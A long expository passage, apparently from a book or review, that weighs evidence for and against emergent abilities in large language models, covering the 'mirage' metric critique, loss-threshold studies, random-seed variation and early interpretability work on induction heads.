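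Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception, a quiz on Hindu mythology and culture, mainly tests memory. The other is a test of the grammar of made-up words, which requires knowledge of linguistic form but little reasoning. Only the quiz is on the list of 137. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning accounted for most of what others had called emergent, and that instruction tuning improved performance without producing real reasoning.

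The result makes it likely that many of the listed abilities share one cause, but it doesn't rule out emergence. The 2022 definition was about performance with examples in the prompt, so if large models can use those examples and small models can't, using them is itself an emergent ability. Removing the examples may also remove information about the form of the answer. Zhao and colleagues note that MMLU scores jump once a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a low score doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge.

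The University of Bath drew much bolder conclusions in *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), its announcement of the study. It called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said they were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Experiments on 2023 models could not support that forecast, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in the same announcement. She said the results did not mean that AI was no threat at all, only that the evidence did not support claims that the complex thinking skills behind specific threats were emerging.

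### The model that "learned" Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* described "emergent properties", skills that AI systems were supposedly teaching themselves. Correspondent Scott Pelley said that a Google program had "adapted on its own" after someone asked it questions in Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM.

Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's paper on PaLM and found that Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, that is about 200 million tokens of Bengali, enough to fill hundreds of books.

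Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesman said the model had learned to translate and answer questions without being trained to do either. James Manyika, a Google vice president, had gone further on the programme, saying that after a little prompting the model could "translate all of Bengali". Emily Bender asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it. AIwire (2023) reported that Mitchell also accused Google of choosing not to find out everything in the training data.

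The broadcast offered no evidence of emergence in the 2022 sense, because it showed one model and no smaller ones to compare it with. It used the word for a skill that nobody had taught the model, and checking that requires knowing what was in the training data. The claim about an unknown language was false. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a narrower and more plausible claim in 2022, that PaLM had not been trained on Bengali sentences paired with English translations. But many websites publish the same text in two languages, and a large crawl of the web could easily pick up such pairs unintentionally. To test the claim, someone with access to the data would have to search for those pairs, remove them, and see whether a model trained on the rest could still translate.

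## Evidence from scoring the same answers differently

A language model's answers stay the same however a researcher scores them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, of Stanford University, used this fact to challenge the claim of emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023). They argued that the jumps in the 2022 survey come from the choice of metric, and that the models themselves improve gradually. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

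"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" defines an emergent ability as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable. This is narrower than the one-sentence definition in the 2022 survey.

### From smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task falls smoothly as its number of parameters, N, grows:

loss = (N / c)^α, where α is negative.

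Since loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of the correct token is

p = e^(−loss),

which rises smoothly towards 1. The next step is to choose a metric. If the answer has L tokens and errors on different tokens are independent,

exact match ≈ p^L.

Edit distance instead counts the tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly

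edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p).

Edit distance changes linearly with p, while exact match stays low until p is high. The table gives both for answers of 5 and 20 tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected errors, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Expected errors, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 | 36% | 1 |
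| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.2 |

On 20-token answers, a model can go from ten errors to four and raise its exact-match score by only about one percentage point. Going from four errors to one then raises the score from 1% to 36%. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the ability appeared between the second row and the third.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the formula is rough. Token errors are not independent, and the assumption of a constant error rate is "empirically false". When a model adds numbers, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, exact match is higher than the formula predicts. If every answer had either all its tokens right or all its tokens wrong, a token accuracy of 80% would give an exact match of 80%, not the 33% the formula predicts.

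The formula also weakens the argument. Exact match equals e^(−L × loss), so for the score to rise from 8% to 80%, the loss on the task has to fall by a factor of 11, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose by that much between the versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, which differ in training compute by a factor of about 14. A scaling law with an exponent of 0.05 would cut the loss on ordinary text by only 12% over the same range. If the formula is even roughly right, GPT-3 was improving at addition far faster than at predicting text in general. Exact match can explain why the small models seemed to make no progress, but not why the larger ones improved so quickly.

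### Success rates too small to see

A small test makes the flat part of the curve look even flatter. With 100 questions, the lowest score above zero is 1%. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on about 90% of such tests, because 0.999^100 is about 0.90. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

A family of models could therefore improve a thousandfold, from one success in a million tries to one in a thousand, and every model would probably still score zero on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. This problem is separate from the choice of metric, although exact match makes it worse by pushing weak models' success rates so close to zero. Edit distance needs far fewer questions to show improvement, since even a weak model gets some tokens right.

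### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored again

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues put two kinds of problem to OpenAI's GPT-3 models: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained two worked examples. They made three predictions:

- Scoring the same answers by edit distance would turn the jump into a gradual improvement.
- A larger test would show that even the small models sometimes got the exact answer.
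- Each extra digit in the answer would multiply the exact-match score by roughly the same factor, and add roughly the same amount to the edit distance.

All three predictions held, at least roughly. The last is the most impressive because it concerns the size of the effect as well as the shape of the curve. The result for small models is real, but the standard it meets is low. A program that always answered 10,999, the most common sum of two four-digit numbers, would be right about once in 9,000 problems.

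The evidence for gradual improvement is weaker than it looks. OpenAI offered only four sizes of model at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had learned three-digit addition between the two largest sizes. Wei and colleagues placed the emergence of that skill at 13 billion parameters, but that version was not available. A line through four points can look smooth even if a sudden change occurs between two of them. Schaeffer and colleagues say that testing too few large models can make abilities appear to emerge suddenly, and their own experiment has the same weakness.

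Edit distance also measures something slightly different from skill at addition. If the correct sum is 8,000 and each digit is a token, 7,999 contains four errors, while 3,000 contains only one. A model could reduce its edit distance just by learning that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits. The re-scored answers therefore show that the smaller models were improving, but not how much of the improvement was in arithmetic.

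### The metrics behind the BIG-bench jumps

Several of the models in the 2022 survey were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that a jump caused by a real change in a model should appear under every sensible metric, while jumps caused by the metrics themselves should appear mostly under a few of them.

They first applied the BIG-bench team's measure of breakthroughness to every available combination of task, metric and model family. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. Because a high value only suggests emergence, they also checked the tasks Wei had listed by hand. There the jumps appeared under four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

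The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If nine in ten of its tasks use them, we would expect about nine in ten of the jumps to appear under them, whatever the cause. The count of 39 metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because eight of them, judging by their names, measure social bias or fairness, where nobody would look for an emerging ability.

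A direct comparison on the same answers is better evidence. Google's LaMDA models were private, but BIG-bench had published their outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. For a question with two options it simplifies to

Brier score = (1 − p)²,

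where p is the probability on the right option, and lower is better. As p rises from 0.40 to 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60, the multiple-choice grade goes 0, 0, 1, 1, while the Brier score goes 0.36, 0.26, 0.24, 0.16. With this metric, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

But a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at identifying the right answer. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one of two options, chosen at random. Its Brier score is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 0.5. A model that gives each option 50% always gets a better score, 0.25, although it is no better at telling which option is right. So the scores in a family of models could improve smoothly for a while just because the models become less overconfident.

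Something like this seems to have happened in LaMDA. In an appendix to the paper under criticism, Wei and colleagues had looked at the probabilities behind three of its emergent multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the average loss fell for both the right and the wrong answers, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two curves separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. On these tasks, much of the hidden progress may have had nothing to do with telling right answers from wrong ones. This is some of the better evidence against the mirage explanation.

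Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that anyone who examines enough curves will find some that jump by chance. They count at least 220 BIG-bench tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and give a total of roughly a million combinations. Multiplying those numbers gives 88,000, so their total is more than ten times too high. Even 88,000 is an overestimate, because not every metric applies to every task. For example, a measure of gender stereotypes doesn't apply to an addition task.

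The warning is still sound, because a fluke that affects one curve in a thousand would appear 88 times in 88,000 curves. Flukes probably explain some of the 2022 cases, especially on small tests like the one with 32 questions. But Wei and colleagues labelled 67 of 210 tasks emergent, which is a large share to attribute to rare accidents.

### Artificial jumps in vision models

If a metric can create a jump, researchers should be able to create one on purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with image-processing networks, for which they knew of no reports of abilities appearing suddenly.

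"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment in which networks of increasing size were trained to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. The paper then defines a new metric, the share of photographs whose error is below a chosen cutoff. With suitable cutoffs, the score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose sharply. Networks that recognised handwritten characters and digits produced similar curves when they received credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

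These experiments prove that a metric can produce a sharp curve from smooth improvement. They cannot show that this happened in language models, because Schaeffer and colleagues, unlike the BIG-bench team, chose their metrics to produce jumps.

The handwriting results also raise a problem for the explanation of multiple-choice tasks. Before the researchers changed the metric, they scored each image as right or wrong, which is as abrupt as the multiple-choice grade, yet accuracy rose gradually. This is probably because images differ in difficulty, so a slightly larger network gets a few more right. All-or-nothing marking of single questions makes the total jump only if many questions change from wrong to right at about the same model size.

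Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each. If the probability a model assigns to the right answer passes 50% on every question at 10 billion parameters, the score jumps. If it passes 50% at 1 billion parameters on some questions, 5 billion on others and 50 billion on the rest, the score rises gradually under the same metric. So the metric alone doesn't explain a jump on a multiple-choice task. One also has to explain why so many questions changed at about the same model size.

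### Jumps that remain after re-scoring

Wei replied to the critics in a 2023 blog post. He agreed that some tasks improve smoothly under a different metric, but denied that all do. His main counterexample is a BIG-bench task in which the model converts between ordinary spelling and the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for speech sounds. On this task, the loss has a large kink at the scale where the score jumps, contrary to the mirage argument's premise that loss falls smoothly. This is one task in one family of models, so it shows at most that the mirage explanation has exceptions.

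Wei also pointed to tasks on which scores jump at the same scale under several metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE. These two count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues answer this well with simulations showing that a small change in the error rate per token can change either score a lot. BLEU multiplies its match scores for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. The simulations did not cover BLEURT, another partial-credit metric under which Wei and colleagues had seen the jumps.

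Alex Tamkin of Anthropic agreed with Wei on the general point. He told Quanta Magazine (*How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 2024) that the literature still contained jumps on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. The best evidence for such jumps comes from researchers who trained many models themselves.

A broader objection is that anyone can straighten a rising curve after the fact by changing the scale. If three models score 1%, 2% and 60%, counting those scores as 1, 2 and 3 removes the jump. This would be a serious problem if Schaeffer and colleagues had invented a new metric for every task, but they used existing ones. The Brier score dates from 1950, edit distance is a standard way to compare strings, and either could have been the obvious choice from the start.

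The objection is stronger against the claim that emergent abilities are predictable. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will jump, or when. Someone who looks for a smooth metric after seeing the results has information that a forecaster lacks. A fairer test would fix one continuous metric before anyone trains the next model, then check whether the improvement stays on the curve.

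Rescaling scores cannot turn a curve that falls and then rises into a steady climb if the new scale keeps the scores in the same order. Wei mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several increases in model size before it suddenly improves. A different metric might remove that dip, but only if it ranked the models differently.

Wei defended the graphs against two further criticisms. The first was that their horizontal axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of scale. He redrew GPT-3's arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the rise from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters was still visible. The second was that improvement would look continuous if researchers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepted this in principle but argued that the early part of the curve would still be flat, and that extending it would still give the wrong forecast.

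Schaeffer and colleagues later became more cautious. In the May 2023 version of their paper, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the published version, they wrote that it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They added that nothing in the paper shows that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that some abilities may really appear abruptly while others only seem to. The title kept the word "mirage", and most people remember the stronger claim.

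*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, offers a sensible checklist for researchers to complete before claiming emergence: try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the worked examples, and look for changes inside the network that precede the jump. The 2022 survey applied some of these checks to a handful of tasks, but most of its cases have never been tested with the full set.

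### Whether a jump matters if it depends on the metric

Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that for many tasks the jump depends on the metric. Re-scoring answers cannot establish that the jump does not matter, because that depends on what people need from a model.

Wei's first reply rests on this difference. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it is still useless, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He is right about addition, so for some uses the best metric is one on which scores jump. Partial credit is natural on other tasks, such as translation, where a result with one poor word is still useful.

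The computer scientist Boaz Barak made the same point with an analogy in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). As an athlete trains to clear a one-metre hurdle, the height of their jumps increases gradually, but their chance of clearing the hurdle rises much more abruptly. For example, if the heights vary from jump to jump with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the chance of success goes from 2% to 50% to 98% as the average height rises from 90 to 100 to 110 centimetres.

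Barak thinks many real tasks, especially those that require reasoning, are like the hurdle because they consist of many steps that must all succeed. For example, a 20-step proof fails if one step is wrong. His argument uses the same mathematics as the mirage argument, but Schaeffer and colleagues treat p^L as a distortion of the smooth quantity p, while Barak thinks it is often the quantity of interest.

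The effect is large when models are already reliable. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising the success rate to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, extends that to about 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives the formula behind these figures and uses it to argue that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in economic value. It also found that the accuracy of real models changes during a long task, and it notes that models may correct their own mistakes, so the formula is a rough guide for long tasks as well as long answers.

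Smooth metrics are still useful when the final result is what matters, because they can give a warning. If a cyberattack needs 20 independent steps to succeed, a tester who counts only completed attacks might see success rates of almost zero, 1% and 36% in three successive models. A tester who scored each step would see 50%, 80% and 95%, and could raise the alarm after the second model, although the jump in completed attacks would be just as dangerous.

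This works only if the tester knows what the steps are. Barak points out that people often can't break a task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it. Even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we might then be unable to predict which new tasks the model will be able to do. Wei wrote in 2023 that he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores from a smoother metric, but that a way to do so would be very significant. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues later found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that the Brier score is not enough on its own for multiple-choice tests.

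Some of the publicity for the mirage paper left out this problem. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, said readers need not worry about stumbling onto AGI, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". That would require a metric that tracks progress towards AGI, improves smoothly, and is in use before AGI arrives. The paper had found smooth metrics for arithmetic and some multiple-choice tasks, but only after the results were in, and researchers had not agreed on what to measure for AGI.

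## Evidence from training many models under controlled conditions

Re-scoring is limited to existing models, and most published scaling curves compare models that differ in more than size. LLaMA and PaLM, for example, were also trained on different text. The curves also tend to have only one model at each size, so nobody can tell whether a jump comes from the size or from a lucky random seed, which determines the model's starting parameters and usually the order of its training text.

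Repeating a training run is expensive, so researchers rarely do it. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a single run for most of its settings, since its main experiments with 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens even without repeats. A few teams have still trained dozens or hundreds of models, either using the same text at every model size or repeating the same recipe with many random seeds.

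### Models with equal loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models shared a basic design and split text into tokens in the same way. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) about every 43 billion tokens and tested these checkpoints on 12 datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics. They also trained 28 other models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

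When Du and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, models of every size fell on roughly the same curve. When they plotted scores against compute, models of different sizes fell on different curves on most tests. A small model that had trained on a lot of text performed like a large model that had trained on less, if their losses were equal. This could explain how LLaMA outperformed the much larger GPT-3, which had trained on less text.

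On eight of the 12 datasets, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three main models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four, so the evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs. The three main models also showed a turning point on three BIG-bench tasks from the 2022 survey.

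The curves show an ability that is absent until the threshold of 2.2 and then improves gradually. This is weaker than the sudden arrival that "emergence" often suggests.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, with L for the loss and η for the threshold,

score above chance = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η,

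where f(L) grows as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α,

where L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as models grow, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. The ability therefore appears once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). To take invented figures, if N₀ is 100 million, α is 0.3, L∞ is 1.7 and the threshold is 2.2, the critical size is about 1 billion parameters. If more training text lowered L∞ to 1.6, the critical size would fall to about 550 million. The formula thus reproduces the pattern in the 2022 survey and also explains why the critical size differs between developers.

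The claim that goes with this definition is easier to refute than the one about size, because two models with the same loss, only one of which had the ability, would count against it. But the claim is hard to check on other companies' models, because the loss also depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. A loss of 2.2 in these models can't be compared directly with the loss of a model trained on another corpus. Public results for LLaMA and for Pythia, a family of open research models, mostly fit a single curve of score against loss. They can't test the threshold, though, because the largest Pythia never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not published curves on either benchmark for partly trained LLaMA models.

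### The threshold under continuous metrics

Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics to see whether all-or-nothing scoring had caused the bend. The probability of the correct option also began to rise only when the loss fell to about 2.2, but the Brier score started to improve earlier.

They attribute the early improvement to the models only becoming less confident, which improves the Brier score without any gain in knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain of answer A averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Only a score below 0.75 therefore beats guessing, and the models did not achieve that until they reached the loss threshold.

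The same reasoning applies to the LaMDA results in the mirage paper, where four jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better on those tasks than assigning every option the same probability. They assumed that the mirage paper divided each score by the number of options, because one of the scores would otherwise be too low. If they are right, performance rose from the level of guessing to something better, even though the curves were smooth.

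They did not re-score the two sets of mathematics problems, which are graded by exact match. On those problems, the probability of each correct step could still be rising slightly where the curve is flat.

### Equal loss with different abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) produced pairs of models with nearly equal loss but different abilities. They started from existing models trained mostly on English, mainly Meta's Llama 2, and continued training them on about 4.5 billion tokens of Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. They trained one version of each model only on the new language and another on text that was 20% English.

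They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on unseen text in the new language, and accuracy on multiple-choice exams in that language.

| Model and language | Perplexity with English | Perplexity without | Accuracy with English | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 2.09 | 2.12 | 34.3% | 32.7% |
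| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

The clearest case is the 13-billion-parameter model, where the version trained without English predicted Basque text slightly better but scored seven points lower on the exams. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the version with English gained eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 of a 10,000-step run, while the other version's score never rose sharply. The two versions had very similar loss curves.

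Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to in-context learning, which they tested with prompts that use almost no language. A prompt might contain "85, 24, 63: 85" and two similar lines, from which the model must infer that it should pick the largest number. The original 7-billion-parameter model got 45% of these right. The version trained only on Basque fell to nearly zero in the first few steps of training and recovered only to 20%, while the version whose training included English ended at 43%.

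Further experiments support this explanation. Models got similar exam results in Basque when the researchers included English in only the first tenth of the training. They also did so without any English when the researchers repeatedly averaged the parameters with earlier values to keep them from changing too fast. Du and colleagues did not intervene in training this way. Berti and colleagues point out that the link found between loss and ability is a correlation, and suspect that both have a common cause.

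The Basque result is consistent with what Du and colleagues measured, because they kept the training text the same, while these pairs of models were trained on different text. But it refutes the broader idea that a model's loss is enough to tell us what it can do. Loss on Basque text measures how well a model predicts Basque, but an exam also requires the model to use the examples in a prompt. A developer that changes its training text between models therefore can't assume that an ability will reappear at the same loss.

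### Hundreds of runs from one recipe

Zhao and colleagues found that one random seed could give an abrupt curve and another a smooth one. To see how often each outcome occurs, they trained small networks hundreds of times. In their main task, networks practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their seed.

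At many sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some networks learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others failed almost completely. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose that successful runs always score 90% and failed runs always score 5%.

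| Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| 70% | 64.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

As the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, the mean score rises from 30.5% to 64.5%, while the typical run's score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trained one model at each of those two sizes would have a 49% chance of seeing the jump, a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing the larger model fail where the smaller one succeeded.

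Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes smoothly as the model's probabilities change. At those sizes the results still fell into two groups, so the clusters did not come from strict marking. For these tasks, that is good evidence against the mirage explanation. The clusters are also evidence against a single critical size, because some networks had the ability at sizes where most did not. There was still a minimum size, as highly successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, in networks with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

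A grammar experiment shows more clearly how the clusters differ. Networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, one that moves the main auxiliary verb and one that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule, which is correct, produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In one setting with 80 seeds, most six-layer networks scored about 100% on such sentences, but some scored 0%. Those that scored 0% had learned the second rule and applied it consistently.

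Random variation between training runs may even explain some curves that fall before they rise. On a counting task, the average score dropped as networks became wider, then recovered. The scores of successful runs kept improving with width, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

### MMLU and the answer format

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues started with small, already trained models from the open Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models again on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. For most settings they trained 80 copies, each starting from different random numbers, though an appendix gives 20 for some runs with the larger model.

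When exam questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one scoring near 0% and one at 25% or above, and they also formed separate clusters when measured by a continuous loss. Above 20%, every copy scored about 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level consistently with only 10% exam questions.

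Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and the copies near 0% scored below that because they did not answer with one of the option letters. "Success" in this experiment therefore meant mainly that a copy had learned to answer in the right form, although some copies in the upper cluster had also recovered a little knowledge. The result shows that luck affects when a model learns a format, but it provides much less evidence about when a model learns law or astronomy.

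The format also matters in ordinary training. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two usual ways of asking a multiple-choice question, using a question about what the Earth's core is mostly made of. In the lettered form, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz, labelled A to D, and the model has to produce the letter B. In the other form, called cloze, the tester leaves out the list, puts each answer after the question in turn, and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

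Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each. The models averaged 25.9% on the lettered version of MMLU, about the same as guessing, and 37.5% on the cloze version of the same questions. They could identify some correct answers but could not yet match them to letters. A 13-billion-parameter model that the team trained longer improved suddenly on the lettered version at about 800 billion tokens. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump at about 400 billion tokens in OLMo, whose cloze score had risen above chance much earlier.

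The cloze version, which omits the letters, can't handle an option such as "none of the above", and Llama 3 70B scored 60.6% on it, compared with 78.7% on the lettered version. But scores on the lettered version depend on both knowledge of the subject and the ability to use letters, so a late, sudden gain in the ability to use letters can look like a late, sudden gain in knowledge.

Psychologists who work with children know that a test can hide an ability by also requiring other skills. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared harder and easier ways of testing the same ability. For grammar, the harder test asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and the easier one checked which sentence they gave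 a higher probability. Models did worse on the harder tests, and the gap was widest for those with fewer parameters or less training.

This weakens the evidence from continuous metrics. If a model cannot connect letters with answers, the probability it gives to the right letter will stay near 25%, even on questions it could answer in another format, and the jump that Madaan and colleagues saw also appeared under a continuous metric. The format could therefore partly explain the bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because a reading test with a similar format improved smoothly from the start, and GSM8K, which has no options, began to improve at about the same loss. Du and colleagues suspect that the four tests that improved late are harder. Testing the same checkpoints with a cloze version of MMLU and a continuous score for GSM8K would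 show how much of the bend remains.

Some evidence suggests that models can acquire knowledge itself abruptly. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by a different Gu and colleagues, who mixed biographies of made-up people into ordinary web text. Below a critical model size or share of biographies, models memorised almost nothing about these people, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The models' loss also changed sharply, so neither answer letters nor all-or-nothing marking can explain the result. The researchers' explanation is that training devotes a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, and below the critical point, learning the biographies reduces it less than other uses of that capacity.

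### Variation in full training runs

The networks in the addition experiment were tiny, and the Qwen models were only partly new, so ordinary training might depend less on luck. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) studied ten full training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, where the loss spiked suddenly during training. Madaan and colleagues' ten models also had similar scores on lettered MMLU, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points.

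These results are weaker evidence against clustering than they seem. On the harder tests, the models in both studies still scored at chance, so there were no successful runs to form a second cluster. Ten runs can also miss rare successes. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding, all ten will fail about 35% of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that models trained with the same recipe agreed only moderately on individual questions, even where accuracy was stable.

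Other full training runs have varied more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when every run used the same text in the same order. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found abilities that appeared abruptly and at random during the full training of models with up to 410 million parameters. Chance therefore affects results outside toy tasks, but these studies do not show how large its effect is in models hundreds of times bigger.

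### Models that developers train once

Frontier models are too expensive to train 80 times. Even Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days to train on 2,048 processors. A developer therefore sees one outcome for each training recipe and has to guess what other runs would have produced.

If the chance of success matters as much as the size, a developer can learn very little from one failed run. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single failed run is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%, and ten failed runs out of ten are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. A company that finds a dangerous ability missing from one model cannot conclude that models of that size are too small to have it, because another run with a new seed might produce it.

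Luck probably matters little for easy abilities. In most of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the largest models succeeded much more reliably than the smaller ones, so a frontier model is unlikely to miss basic arithmetic through bad luck. Luck should matter most for abilities that a new model can only just learn. If there were 20 such abilities, each with an independent 50% chance of appearing, a training run would usually produce 6 to 14 of them. A second run would produce a different set, though the two models might have almost the same loss. The average over all 20 could still rise smoothly from one generation of models to the next.

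That picture is a hypothesis, since nobody has repeated a frontier training run often enough to test it. In the small experiments, the Qwen copies that failed with few exam questions in their training text succeeded with more. Developers can therefore make up for an unlucky start with extra training on a task, but only for abilities they know to look for.

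## Evidence from inside the network

A model's score may jump because the network has just acquired a new mechanism, or because it has finished a slow process that the test could not detect until the last step. Both would produce the same graph of scores, so researchers distinguish them by comparing checkpoints from a single training run and examining how the numbers inside the network change.

Most of this work concerns attention heads, which are parts of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. For each token *i*, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. Then

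head's output for token *i* = Σ (weight on token *j*) × (information from token *j*).

A head's attention pattern is its full set of attention weights for a text. Early in training, a head often spreads these weights almost evenly across tokens, but later it may put nearly all the weight on one useful token.

### Induction heads

The best-known attention heads complete repeated sequences. If "the Dursleys" has appeared in a text and "Durs" appears again, the model can use what followed it last time to predict "leys". This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, called an induction head, attends to a token whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of that token coming next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones.

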